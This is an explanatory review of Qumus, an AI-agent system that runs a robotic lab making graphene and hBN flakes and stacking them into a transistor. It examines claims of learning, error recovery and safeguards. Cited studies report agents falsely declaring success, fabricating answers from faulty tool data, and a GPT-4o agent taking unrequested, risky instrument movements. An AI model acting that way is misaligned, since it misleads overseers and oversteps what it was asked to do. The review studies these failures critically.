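Using a single request is a further limitation, because a model's reliability can vary by task. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of individual attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all three attempts on about 24% of the tasks, but it did so on 48.8%. The model therefore solved some tasks almost every time and seldom solved others. A model could likewise reliably fetch any graphene flake but do poorly on a request that requires more judgement.

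### Harder tasks and newer models

On harder tasks, the choice of model can determine whether an agent succeeds. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports success rates from 12.8% to 85.6% for 13 models that controlled robots through the same software. More reasoning raised every model's success rate, by as much as 17.2 percentage points.

The choice of model matters less among the best models. Across 18 models in *ShellBench*, scores typically spanned 47.9 points when the model changed and 8.3 when the surrounding software changed. Among the five highest-scoring models, the figures were 7.9 and 9.6, so the software mattered about as much as the model. Ready-made operations also narrow the gap between models. When Gao and colleagues gave four weaker agents skills for grasping and placing objects, those agents gained 10 to 27 points, but none caught up with the strongest.

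For the basic graphene request, any of the six models will probably work, and cost or speed may be a better reason to choose one than its "personality". The choice should matter more when the agents must interpret a failure or design an unfamiliar experiment.

The Qumus study used model versions that are no longer current, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, for its demonstration of error recovery, Gemini 3 Pro. By November 2026, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* was testing Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In its robot tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35.2% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 82.8%, so changing versions within one model family can matter more than changing makers.

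## Did Qumus learn from its failures when asked for a larger flake?

Qumus changed its settings in response to its results, but the experiment cannot show that the changes helped. The team reported one session, in which four runs failed and the fifth succeeded. A machine that used the same recipe every time could easily have had the same results.

Shi and colleagues typed "I want a graphene flake larger than 200 µm2" with the records erased and Claude Sonnet 4.6 powering the agents. In each run, Qumus chose four peeling settings (temperature, time, massages and speed), peeled a chip and searched it.

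The first recipe gave what the team calls a near miss, presumably a flake slightly too small. Qumus then tried other settings. Some produced significantly fewer flakes, so it moved back towards the recipes that had worked better. The fifth run produced the larger flake, which Graphene-Info and the news site ForkLog both say measured 245 square micrometres, about the area of a square 16 micrometres on each side.

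A flake of that size is useful but not exceptional. Courtney and colleagues at Stanford made free-standing single layers with their peeling machine, and half of those above 200 square micrometres were larger than 310. The group usually wants more than 400 for stacks of twisted graphene.

### What counted as a hypothesis

Shi and colleagues say that Qumus formed hypotheses and tested them. In this experiment, a hypothesis was a recipe plus the expectation that it would yield a large enough flake, which is a prediction about one outcome. A hypothesis about how peeling works might be that a warmer chip holds graphene more firmly and so keeps larger single layers. To test that, an experimenter would peel several chips at each of two temperatures and keep everything else the same.

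Five runs are too few for this kind of test. Even the simplest model, where each setting has its own fixed effect, has five unknowns: a baseline and one effect for each of the four settings. Five well-chosen runs could be just enough to determine these numbers, but would leave no data for estimating how much the results vary by chance. Qumus could have given a sensible reason for every change and still been wrong about which setting mattered.

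### What the near miss suggests

The team thinks the strong first recipe probably reflects knowledge from Claude's training data. This is plausible, since researchers have published peeling recipes for two decades. For example, Courtney and colleagues list 90 °C and 1 millimetre per second as representative values for peeling by hand.

After the team erased the laboratory's history, Qumus still had other sources of information. The Project Manager agent can search the literature online, and the control software restricts each setting to a permitted range. If people chose those ranges because they work, even a random recipe within them may be reasonable. The preprint does not make clear whether the team also removed the recipes stored in Qumus's skills.

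A near miss would be stronger evidence of knowledge if most other recipes failed badly. But temperature and peeling speed made little difference on the Stanford machine, where most combinations gave yields close to the average. Some of Qumus's recipes did yield much less than others, which could mean that heating time or massages matter more, or that those chips yielded less by chance.

### How another robot searched for a better recipe

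Yang and colleagues had already given a robot a similar problem, but used Bayesian optimization instead of a language model. They wanted a recipe that yields many single layers of tungsten diselenide larger than 100 square micrometres. They generated 12,000 possible combinations of four settings, including the type of tape and the number of folds.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the trials completed so far. The model predicts a score for every untried recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A formula called an acquisition function then picks the next trial. Yang and colleagues alternated between three such functions. One favours the recipe with the largest expected improvement on the best score so far, another favours the recipe most likely to bring any improvement, and the third favours recipes about which little is known.

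The group began with ten recipes chosen to be as informative as possible about the four settings. The algorithm picked the next 20, making 30 trials, or 0.25% of the possible combinations. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 2.5%. In each trial the robot peeled four chips and averaged the results, so the search used 120 chips. Qumus, by contrast, apparently judged each recipe on a single chip.

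The researchers also had to decide what to optimize. The two obvious measures, the number of single layers and their total area, varied too much between peels at identical settings. One likely reason is that the tape sometimes carries more crystal. The group found that chips with more thick crystal also tended to have more single layers, so an algorithm that optimized the raw count might favor a recipe just because its tape carried more crystal.

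They replaced the count with a score called LEAP, for "large exfoliated area performance":

LEAP = a₁ × n/N + a₂ × S/(100 × N)

N is the number of single-layer flakes larger than 10 square micrometres, n is the number larger than 100, and S is the total area of the N flakes. The constants a₁ and a₂ weight the two parts. The first part is the share of the N flakes that are larger than 100 square micrometres, and the second is their average area in units of 100 square micrometres.

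Suppose that both constants are 1 and a chip has 50 single layers, of which 10 are large, with a total area of 4,000 square micrometres. The score is 10/50 + 4,000/5,000 = 1.0. If the tape had carried twice as much crystal and every number in both fractions had doubled, the raw count would rise from 50 to 100, but the score would still be 1.0.

The score ignores how many flakes there are, which is a weakness. A chip whose only flake measured 150 square micrometres would score 2.5, well above the chip with ten large flakes. Averaging over four chips makes such a fluke less likely to mislead the algorithm, but a recipe that reliably left a few large flakes would still score higher than one that left many of mixed sizes.

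The best score came by about the 23rd trial. The group also simulated 100 random searches, which needed an average of 485 trials to do as well. However, the robot did not peel any chips for the random searches. Their scores came from a statistical model fitted to earlier peels. When the group checked this model against ten other recipes, it was least accurate for those that had yielded almost nothing.

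The comparison is also about finding the very best score, and random search does much better when the goal is only a good recipe. Thirty random picks have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one recipe from the top tenth. Qumus had this easier kind of task, because any flake larger than 200 square micrometres would do.

Graphene-Info calls the five Qumus runs "optimization cycles", but Shi and colleagues describe no statistical model that chose the recipes. The language model read the earlier results and proposed the next settings. This helps when data are scarce, because the model can use general knowledge from the first run onward, while Yang's algorithm needed ten trials before it could start. However, a language model may not allow for noise, and may treat one poor chip as proof of a poor recipe.

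### Could the fifth run have been luck?

Qumus succeeded after four failures, but that order does not by itself show that it learned. The request was for one flake, so the session ended when Qumus found it. Any search that stops at its first success will end with its best run, even if it picks every recipe at random.

Suppose that Qumus learned nothing and each run had the same 20% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in five runs would be

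1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67%.

Two-thirds of such sessions would succeed. The table gives this share for other fixed rates, along with the chance of the exact sequence that occurred.

| Chance of success in each run | At least one success in five runs | Four failures, then a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 67% | 8.2% |
| 35% | 88% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 97% | 3.1% |

Results from the Stanford machine give a rough idea of what rate is realistic. Courtney and colleagues peeled onto 33 wafers, covering 25 square centimetres of each, and found 1,030 single layers larger than 200 square micrometres. Of these, 356 were free-standing, or 0.43 per square centimetre. If such flakes are scattered at random, a chip of one square centimetre has a 35% chance of holding at least one (1 − e^(−0.43)), and a chip half that size has a 19% chance. These figures average over all the settings the group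 tried, and the group made no attempt to learn from one wafer to the next.

If flakes attached to thicker graphite also count, the chance for one square centimetre rises to 71%, and the chance of four failures in a row falls below 1%. Qumus's chance of success was probably lower than 71%, perhaps because it covered less of each chip with graphite or because its software missed some flakes. The two machines also used different crystals, so the Stanford numbers can't establish the true rate for Qumus. They do show that a success rate of 20% or more is realistic without any learning.

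Four failures followed by a success are almost no evidence either way about whether Qumus learned. If its chance of success rose by ten percentage points per run, from 20% in the first to 60% in the fifth, it would produce that sequence 10.1% of the time. If its chance stayed at 20%, it would do so 8.2% of the time. The sequence is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with this rate of learning as with none.

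The middle of the session is ambiguous too. Qumus saw yields fall after it changed the settings and concluded that the new recipes were worse. It may have been right, but the next few chips after an unusually good first one tend to be worse even with the same recipe, because most chips are closer to average. If Qumus then returned to something close to its first recipe, it might have succeeded just as soon by repeating that recipe from the start.

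### Controls that would separate learning from luck

The simplest improvement would be to repeat the whole session. Shi and colleagues call it "a representative run", but they do not report how many others there were or how they ended. With 20 sessions, each starting with an erased history, they could measure how often Qumus succeeds within five runs and whether later runs within a session go better than earlier ones.

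Repeats alone would not explain the success, so the team would also need sessions in which Qumus kept its first recipe throughout. If Qumus succeeded more often when it could change the recipe, it learned something useful during the session. Sessions with random recipes from the permitted range would test Claude's prior knowledge. If the fixed first recipe succeeded more often than the random ones, Claude's opening guess was a good one.

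These comparisons would take time. If Qumus succeeded in 90% of sessions and the fixed recipe in 67%, the team would need about 50 sessions of each to detect that difference with the usual 80% power and 5% false-positive rate. At 50 minutes per run, the fixed-recipe sessions alone would occupy the machine for nearly six days.

A shorter test would compare the first recipe with the fifth, alternating between them and using the same batch of graphite. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, about 23 peels with each recipe would be enough, taking 38 hours in total. Recording the area of every flake, not just whether one passed the threshold, would probably reduce the number of peels needed. The test would show whether the final recipe was better, but not whether Qumus found it efficiently.

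Another useful control is to give the agent false results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) describes a test in which an AI agent chose experiments after seeing earlier outcomes shuffled among the experiments. The agent did about as well as with the true results, so the language models in that study were relying on what they already knew, even though they appeared to be responding to the data.

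Newer models are better at learning from experimental results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) revisited the question using CRISPR screens, which alter many genes to find the few that affect a cell in a particular way. Every language model tested performed worse when the researchers withheld the results of earlier rounds. A system trained specifically for this kind of search still did better than the language models.

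The benefit is not automatic, however. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model repeatedly adjusted the software that chose which samples to test. This had no detected advantage over a single recommendation, although the study could not rule out a small one. That system had 672 measurements to learn from by its last round. Qumus had the results of four failed runs, so it could have learned something reliable about its settings only if they had a large and obvious effect.

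### Is Qumus "self-evolving"?

Shi and colleagues call Qumus "intrinsically self-evolving". The record in its databases grows, as does its collection of recipes and workflows, some of which Qumus has put together itself and tried on the machine. The Project Manager can draw on both when a new request arrives. Shi and colleagues describe no change to the language model, such as retraining.

Searching through past failures might save Qumus from repeating them, which is also why human research groups keep notebooks. The team cites Qumus's ability to plan from past experiments as evidence of self-evolution. This ability shows that Qumus has a memory it can consult, but showing improvement over time would require better results, such as fewer runs per large flake. The preprint reports no such measurement.

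The large-flake experiment doesn't show whether Qumus can use recipes from earlier weeks or projects, because the team emptied its memory before the experiment began. Qumus kept track of its results over four hours, and Shi and colleagues cite the session as a demonstration of long-term memory. But it had to remember only a handful of recipes and outcomes, which easily fit in the text a current language model can read at each step.

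The team could test the claim by repeating the request in some sessions with the record of the first five runs and in others without it. If memory helps, Qumus should need fewer runs when it can read the record. The same comparison with a different crystal would show whether anything it learned about graphite carries over.

Memory could also preserve mistakes. If Qumus tried ten recipes once each, and each had a 20% chance of success, about two would succeed and the database would list them as successes. The next time a user asked for a large flake, Qumus might rate one of those two as more likely to work and choose it, but its chance would still be 20%. To avoid this, the database would need results from several chips for each recipe, as in Yang's trials, and a record of how much those results varied.

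## How did Qumus recover when something went wrong?

Qumus recovered from two failures in one session by starting again with a new chip each time. It first detected that a chip had disappeared, then later that it still had no flakes of the right material. The preprint does not show that Qumus identified why the second attempt failed.

### Three chips

A user asked Qumus, whose agents were running on Gemini 3 Pro, for hBN. Qumus peeled hBN onto a chip, but a researcher removed the chip while the machine was still processing it and didn't tell the system, so the workflow failed. Qumus checked the overhead cameras, confirmed that the chip was gone and planned a new peel.

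On the second chip, the Processing Agent, which operates the hardware, entered the material as "Graphene" instead of "hBN". The flake-finding software compares colours with benchmarks for the named material, so the search produced no hBN flakes. Qumus then peeled hBN onto a third chip, searched it with what Shi and colleagues call "updated parameters", and found hBN flakes.

Shi and colleagues describe the wrong name as a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a language model makes up. Nobody planned this error, so it is a more natural test than the missing chip, which the researcher removed on purpose. The overhead cameras are also there specifically to track chips.

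### Did Qumus find the wrong label?

Qumus can notice a missing chip just by comparing the camera map with what should be on the stage. To notice a missing result, it has to remember the request and check the database for a matching flake. Diagnosis is harder because several faults can leave the same gap in the database. The peel may have left no good flakes, the microscope may have been out of focus, or the search may have used the wrong material name. *LabRobFail* (2026), a set of simulated laboratory failures, accordingly scores how well an AI system detects a failure separately from how well it classifies the failure or plans a correction.

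According to the caption to the team's figure, Qumus "recognized no hBN flake is recorded in the database", which describes a missing result. Press accounts make stronger claims that the preprint does not support. The Quantum Insider writes that Qumus "again identified the inconsistency", and Graphene-Info writes of it "correcting a mislabelled hBN flake".

Qumus then made a new chip, as it would after a poor peel, which suggests that it missed the cause. The second chip may well have held usable hBN, so an experimenter who noticed the wrong name would probably have searched that chip again under the right name. That would have saved a chip and the time for another peel.

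The phrase "updated parameters" is ambiguous. If the parameters included the material name, Qumus may have found the mistake and restarted anyway. If they were peeling settings, such as temperature or speed, it changed a recipe that may have been fine. The log of the agents' reasoning should show which parameters changed.

### Why starting again often works

A restart is a reasonable response to a random mistake. Suppose an agent gives the wrong material name in one run out of ten, independently each time. The chance of three wrong names in a row is one in a thousand, so Qumus would nearly always succeed within three chips without understanding the error.

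Trying again does not fix a persistent fault. If a person labels a slide of hBN with the code for graphite and a user asks for graphene, Qumus will peel hBN, look for graphene and probably find none. The next chip from that slide will fail for the same reason. The failures would end only if Qumus diagnosed the fault or happened to switch to another slide.

Current models are much better at retrying than at diagnosing what went wrong. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 40 simulated robot-arm tasks, each with at least one hidden obstacle, such as a clear lid over a box. GPT-6 Astra completed 50% of the trials on the first attempt and 86.7% within three. On tasks where the scene could be reset, three attempts raised its success rate from 45% to 62% when each retry went to a fresh agent with no memory of the earlier failure, and to 86% when the agent had that memory.

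In the same experiment, diagnosis was the main obstacle for the strongest models. Telling Claude Opus 5.5 the hidden cause of a failure raised its recovery rate from 43% to 93%, so it could usually carry out the repair once it knew what was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro is an older model, and nothing in the hBN run suggests it would have been better at diagnosis. The comparison is imperfect because the agents in *LEAF* controlled the arm themselves, while Qumus calls ready-made operations.

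### Errors that leave a believable record

Qumus restarted because it detected that it had not met the request. It would have no reason to restart if an error produced a flake recorded in the database with the right name, thickness and size. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) similarly distinguishes explicit failures, such as a device error or a timeout, from implicit ones, such as an instrument that slowly drifts out of calibration.

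Suppose a user wants an hBN flake 10 to 20 nanometres thick to insulate graphene from a gate above it. The laboratory has started a new batch of chips with a slightly different oxide coating, which changes the colours of the flakes. A flake 25 nanometres thick now has a colour closest to the benchmark for 10 to 20 nanometres, so the software records it in that band.

Each later step relies on this record. The Lab Manager finds a flake that matches the request, and the lead agent reports success. When the Device Expert designs the stack, its flake selector confirms that the outline of the hBN covers the graphene. A closer photograph shows a clean, even flake, because only its recorded thickness is wrong.

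The finished transistor would also work. The charge that a gate adds per volt is inversely proportional to the thickness of the insulator, so an experimenter who assumed 15 nanometres when the insulator was actually 25 would overestimate the added charge by a factor of about 1.7. The gate sweep would still have its usual peak, but stretched along the voltage axis. The database would record that the peeling recipe had produced a flake of the requested thickness, and the Project Manager might recommend the recipe again. Measuring a few flakes from each batch of chips with an atomic force microscope would reveal the error.

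The wrong material name could have caused a similar problem. If the software matched any of the hBN flakes on the second chip to a graphene colour, it may have stored them as graphene. Qumus checks its inventory before it peels anything, so the next person to ask for graphene could have received hBN, an insulator. Shi and colleagues do not report what the database held for that chip.

### When a failed measurement looks like a bad result

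A failure can also lead to poor choices of later experiments. *AI for Science in Space* (2026), a review of autonomous laboratories, argues that a laboratory must distinguish operational failures from genuine negative results, or its optimizer may learn a false relationship between settings and outcomes. If Qumus logged its second hBN run as a recipe that yielded no flakes, it recorded a naming error as evidence about how well the peeling recipe worked.

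*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a real laboratory. An AI agent ran a robot that mixed ethanol with a detergent and measured the angle at which a droplet of the mixture met a surface. The target was 65°, but the agent's program recorded every failed trial as 180°, an extremely bad result.

The robot could not prepare one mixture, with 60% ethanol, from its stock solutions, and the program recorded the failure as 180°. The optimizer's next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. Later, two measurements failed at 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, because a backlight had shifted and the software could not trace the droplet's outline. The program recorded 180° for these too, which steered the search away from a promising region.

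A person found that the backlight had shifted but did not tell the agent. When the agent reviewed the results, it still recognized that a failed measurement should count as missing data. It proposed a new search that kept the 18 valid observations and retried a failed measurement up to twice, and the operator approved. The agent had diagnosed the fault in its records without learning about the backlight. Shi and colleagues do not document a diagnosis of a record or instrument fault in the hBN run.

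Agents can also accept bad data without noticing. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), researchers introduced faults into software tools such as databases and file systems. Agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68% of cases, but 6 to 26% of the runs with faults ended in a confident, made-up answer, usually because the agent accepted the faulty data when it first saw them, before any retry. In *LEAF*, on two tasks with failures that were hard to see, agents declared success in 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd but explained it away as normal.

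### Safeguards

The Qumus team lets the agents call only predefined operations with settings inside fixed ranges, so the agents cannot send their own motor commands or heat a stage beyond its permitted limit.

The agents' database tools are read-only, so an agent that makes a mistake cannot delete or rewrite the inventory. The system's software still adds records as it works, so false entries can still get in. Read-only access probably also means that an agent that finds a wrong thickness in the database has to leave the correction to a person.

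Other rules exist only as text in the agents' prompts. Each agent must stay within its role and reject unsupported assumptions, and the lead agent must not "hallucinate capabilities". A language model can fail to follow such instructions, as happened in the hBN run. Restrictions on tools are more dependable. For example, the Lab Manager cannot move a chip because it has no tool for doing so.

A person can stop a run from the web page, correct a proposed stack design by hand and set a maximum number of steps. If a fault persists, the step limit would eventually end a cycle of useless peels. The stop button helps only if someone is watching and recognizes the problem.

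None of these safeguards blocks a wrong but valid material name, because "graphene" is a permitted value and searching for it is a permitted operation. A simple automatic check could have caught the mistake by refusing any search whose material name doesn't match the crystal on record. The slide's QR code identifies the crystal, and the databases link materials, chips and flakes. Möller and colleagues built a similar check into their droplet robot, whose interface accepts a measurement only if the mixture the robot reports matches the one the agent requested.

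### How often agents fail on real instruments

The hBN run is a single case, so it gives almost no information about how often Qumus recovers. One recovery in one attempt is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true recovery rate as low as 5%. To support their description of Qumus as robust, Shi and colleagues would need to introduce each kind of fault many times and check the resulting flakes independently.

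Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on real hardware in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*. Their system, AILA, has one agent that operates the microscope and another that analyses the data. They wrote 100 tasks, ranging from basic operation to multi-step experiments, and ran each task three times with each of four language models. GPT-4o did best, succeeding 65% of the time. The table covers all 300 trials for each model.

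| Model | Trials with an error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% |

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the kinds of error are more useful. GPT-4o wrote faulty code in 21.7% of trials, which accounts for most of its failures. Qumus largely avoids this problem because its agents call existing hardware operations instead of writing the code for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often gave the job to the wrong agent, in 28.3% of trials. Qumus delegates a lot, so it could make the same mistake.

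GPT-4o also failed to follow instructions in 5.7% of trials. In one case, the researchers told it only to change the cantilever, the flexible lever that holds the microscope's tip, but it also made potentially risky tip movements. The researchers call such unrequested actions "sleepwalking". AILA could use error messages to revise faulty code up to 20 times, but code that takes unrequested actions can run without producing an error message.

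Mandal and colleagues responded by not giving the agents instructions for delicate operations, such as laser alignment, which they left to trained people. They chose not to have a person review each risky action because waiting for approval would slow the laboratory down.

### Who repairs other autonomous laboratories

People still deal with many physical faults in autonomous laboratories. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes nights at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix, bake and test powders to make new materials. The work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and the robots cannot always reset themselves. The system then alerts a graduate student, who logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem.

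Some engineers design for this kind of help instead of trying to eliminate it. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that lets a person take control of a laboratory robot during a fault, and reports tests in three fault scenarios. Qumus needed no such help in the hBN run, but it also faced no jam or spill. With the chip missing, the bench was clear for a new one, and the wrong name existed only in software.

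The A-Lab has also had trouble with results that looked sound, a problem that can arise without any mechanical failure. In 2023, its operators reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected.

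## How was the transistor made, and was it shown to work?

Qumus assembled a stack with the structure of a graphene transistor. The device probably works, but the preprint contains no electrical measurement to confirm it. After a user asked for a "graphene transistor", the Lab Manager checked the stock, the Device Expert planned the stack and the Processing Agent built it. The Quantum Insider reports that the job took about 90 minutes and involved roughly 30 procedural steps and 18 calls in which the agents made decisions.

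Even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over 30 steps. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the whole job would succeed 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). At 95% per step, it would succeed only 21% of the time. Checks along the way help if they catch a failed step while the machine can still repeat it.

### What was ready before the run

Qumus already had graphene flakes in stock from earlier peeling, so the 90 minutes did not include making the graphene for the channel. It had also peeled the hBN itself, probably before the run, since peeling and searching another chip would have taken nearly half of that time. Graphene-Info writes that Qumus went "from raw exfoliated material to a complete graphene FET" (field-effect transistor) in about an hour and a half. "Raw exfoliated material" here means flakes on chips, not lumps of crystal.

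People made the metal contacts. They started with conductive silicon coated in silicon dioxide, drew the contact pattern by electron-beam lithography, etched the exposed areas and deposited gold. The etching probably sank the contacts into the oxide, so a flake laid across them would have a smaller step to bend over.

People made the contacts first, which also decided part of the design, including the distance between the contacts and therefore the length of the channel. Ready-made contacts are the practical choice for the robot because the minilab has no lithography equipment, but they require Qumus to find flakes that fit a fixed pattern.

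The researchers said in The Quantum Insider that people only had to supply raw materials and electricity for the simpler request for graphene. The transistor also needed a chip that someone had processed in several steps with specialized equipment.

### How the software arranges the flakes

The Device Expert's software first turns the photographs of the flakes and contacts into binary masks, which are grids of pixels marked 1 where the object is present and 0 where it is absent. The software also divides the contacts into regions by function, such as the source, where current enters the channel, and the drain, where it leaves.

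It then picks a piece of hBN to cover the graphene. For each candidate, it tries different rotations and positions to find the one that covers the most graphene:

coverage = graphene pixels under the hBN / all graphene pixels

If the graphene occupies 10,000 pixels and one hBN flake covers at most 8,200 of them, the coverage is 82% and the other 18% stays exposed. The software rejects flakes that cover too little, though the team does not give the threshold. It then gives priority to flakes with a larger usable area.

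Next, the software places both flakes over the contacts. It describes the device as a set of geometric constraints, which can require two objects to touch, overlap or stay apart. In a transistor, the graphene must reach both the source and the drain, and the hBN must lie over the graphene. Because every object is on the same pixel grid, the software can test a constraint by counting pixels.

The program makes a rough placement by lining up the centres and long axes of the masks. It then improves the placement with differential evolution, a search method that works with a whole population of candidate layouts. Each layout is a list of numbers giving the position and angle of every flake. To create a new layout, the basic version of the method takes three existing ones, a, b and c, and calculates

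trial = a + F × (b − c)

where F is a fixed fraction. The program mixes some of the trial's numbers into a fourth layout and keeps the result only if it scores at least as well as that layout did.

Here is one step for a single flake, with invented numbers for its horizontal position, vertical position and angle. Let a be (12 µm, 5 µm, 30°), b be (16 µm, 3 µm, 40°), c be (10 µm, 7 µm, 20°) and F be 0.5. The difference b − c is (6 µm, −4 µm, 20°), and half of that is (3 µm, −2 µm, 10°). Adding this to a gives the trial, (15 µm, 3 µm, 40°).

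Early in the search the layouts differ a lot, so the trial steps are large. As the layouts converge on a good arrangement, the steps get smaller. The method suits this problem because an irregular flake may fit fairly well in several orientations, and a search that only made small improvements to one layout could get stuck in a mediocre fit.

Once the constraints are set, ordinary numerical software works out where the flakes go. The language model identifies the parts a graphene transistor needs (a channel, two contacts and a protective cover) and calls the right tools in the right order. Current models can do this from textbook knowledge. Designing a device with several gates, or with a particular twist between layers, would be harder.

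The layout is also based only on geometry. A mask doesn't show cracks, wrinkles or adhesive residue, so a device whose layout satisfies every constraint can still conduct badly.

### Finding the same flake again

The robotic arm places the chip with the chosen flake under the microscope and loads a polymer stamp into its holder. The chip never returns to exactly the same position or angle, so the software has to locate the flake again.

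It begins with the bottom-left corner of the chip. The software matches the live image of the corner to a stored photograph and calculates how far the chip has turned. If the flake was originally x to the right of the corner and y above it, and the chip has since turned anticlockwise by an angle θ, the new distances are

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

If a chip is turned by 2°, a flake that was 3,000 micrometres to the right of a reference point and 2,000 above it ends up 2,928 to the right and 2,103 above. Without a correction for the turn, the microscope would be centred 126 micrometres away from the flake, about eight times the width of the large flake that Qumus made in its five-run search.

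At this distance, an error of 0.1° in the measured angle would put the same flake about 6 micrometres out of place, which is too much for stacking. The software therefore makes a second, finer match using the flake's surroundings. It takes the central part of an image stored during the original search, rotates it through a range of angles and slides it across the live view, scoring the match at each position. It tries coarse changes in angle first, then finer ones around the best match.

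The software makes this comparison using outlines of the flakes instead of the photographs, so a change in brightness has less effect. The method should work well when a chip has many irregular flakes, since their arrangement is distinctive. On a nearly empty chip, it would have fewer outlines to compare.

### Pick-up and release

The machine lowers the stamp, with its polycarbonate film, towards the chip until Newton's rings appear. These light and dark rings form when light reflected from the film interferes with light reflected from the chip. The gap between the film and the chip changes by half a wavelength from one bright ring to the next, or about 275 nanometres for green light, so the rings show the last stage of the approach far more precisely than the blurred view of the stamp does.

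The software detects contact by subtracting an earlier reference image from the live one and looking for a region whose brightness has changed enough. It filters out regions of the wrong size or shape, which might be caused by dust or vibration, and takes the first region that passes as the point of contact. The machine can then move this point to a better place relative to the flake.

As the stamp continues down, the contact area spreads outwards. The software tracks the area's edge and starts lifting the stamp only when the area covers the whole flake plus a safety margin. Lifting too early might leave the flake behind or pull on only part of it. Davari and colleagues describe a gentler manual method, in which the operator closes the final gap by warming the stamp so that it expands. Qumus instead relies on the camera to guide the stamp's motion.

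The stamp lifts the hBN first. The machine then aligns the hBN over the graphene according to the layout, and the hBN picks up the graphene. At selected points, the software judges whether the transfer worked by searching the current view for the outline of the target flake. For example, it checks whether a flake that should be on the stamp is still on the chip. Without this check, the machine could carry an empty stamp to the contacts and report a finished device.

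Finally, the machine lowers the two layers onto the gold contacts and melts the polycarbonate to release them. The team's last photograph shows the stack after a solvent has dissolved the polycarbonate, but the preprint does not identify who did this. The hardware list contains no solvent bath, and the stacking workflow has no washing step, so a person probably did it.

That is a small job, but it affects how literally to take Graphene-Info's statement that the process runs from bulk crystals to functional devices "all without human intervention". It also leaves unclear whether the 90 minutes include the wash. Davari and colleagues expect washing at this stage to do little harm, because the layers already cover each other's inner faces.

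### The finished structure

From top to bottom, the device consists of the following layers.

| Layer | Function | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| hBN | Protects the graphene | Qumus peeled it from a supplied crystal |
| Graphene | Channel | Qumus peeled it from supplied graphite |
| Gold, beneath parts of the graphene | Contacts | People made them |
| Silicon dioxide | Insulates the channel from the gate | Part of the supplied chip |
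| Conductive silicon | Gate | Part of the supplied chip |

The hBN and the gate are on opposite sides of the graphene, so the hBN's thickness barely changes the gate's effect on the graphene.

The graphene lies directly on oxide, so it lacks the main electrical benefit of hBN, which is higher mobility. Exfoliated graphene typically has a mobility of 10,000 to 15,000 square centimetres per volt-second on silicon dioxide and 25,000 to 140,000 on hBN, according to *Experimental review of graphene* (2011). The cover still protects the graphene from the air and the stamp.

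Leaving out the lower sheet of hBN let Qumus, which cannot do lithography, finish the transistor. hBN is an insulator, so a sheet large enough to lie under all of the graphene would separate the graphene from the ready-made contacts. Researchers who enclose graphene in hBN on both sides often etch through the stack and attach metal to the exposed edge, which would require more lithography after stacking.

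### No published electrical test

To support its claim that a transistor was made, the team provides photographs of the assembly, an image of the finished stack at 100 times magnification and a schematic drawing. The team reports no current, resistance or gate voltage in the text or captions.

Press accounts go further than the preprint. The Quantum Insider writes that the structure "functioned as an atomically thin field-effect transistor", and Graphene-Info calls it a "working graphene FET", but neither cites a measurement. Both may have assumed that "transistor" in the preprint meant a tested device, though the word can also describe a structure built to a transistor's design.

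The photographs are good evidence that the transistor was assembled. At 100 times magnification, a person can see whether the hBN covers the graphene, whether the graphene reaches the contacts and whether large bubbles or folds have formed. These are the things most likely to go wrong in a first attempt at automated stacking, and getting them right is an achievement.

An optical microscope would not reveal some faults, though. It cannot resolve details much smaller than about 300 nanometres, so a narrow crack across the graphene could be hard to see even though it would stop the current. A thin film of residue between the graphene and the gold could have the same effect, and damage to the oxide might let current leak from the gate into the channel. None of these faults is especially likely in any one device, and researchers have made working transistors of this general design for two decades.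 But the test matters more for a robot that presses, heats and peels in its own way than for an experienced person, because nobody yet knows how often the robot's devices fail.

The equipment the team describes includes no instrument for measuring the transistor electrically. In its prompt, the lead agent's purpose is "fabricating and characterizing quantum devices", but the listed skills cover peeling, searching, designing and stacking. To measure the transistor, someone would have to connect it to a voltage source and a meter.

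### What a gate sweep would show

For a careful measurement, the experimenter uses four contacts in a row along the graphene. A known current I flows between the outer two, and a voltmeter reads the voltage V between the inner two. The resistivity is

ρ = (W/L) × (V/I)

where W is the width of the graphene and L is the distance between the inner contacts. For a strip 10 micrometres wide with 20 micrometres between the inner contacts, a current of 1 microampere and a reading of 2 millivolts give a resistivity of 1,000 ohms. The voltmeter draws almost no current, so the resistance where gold meets graphene has little effect on the reading. According to *Experimental review of graphene*, uncertainty about the ratio of length to width usually leaves an error of about 10%.

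The experimenter repeats the reading while stepping the gate voltage. The gate and the graphene act as the two plates of a capacitor, so the number of charge carriers that the gate adds per unit area is

n = ε₀ε × V_g / (t × e)

Here ε₀ is the permittivity of free space, ε is the relative permittivity of the oxide (about 3.9), V_g is the gate voltage, t is the thickness of the oxide and e is the charge of an electron. If the oxide has a common thickness of 285 nanometres, one volt adds

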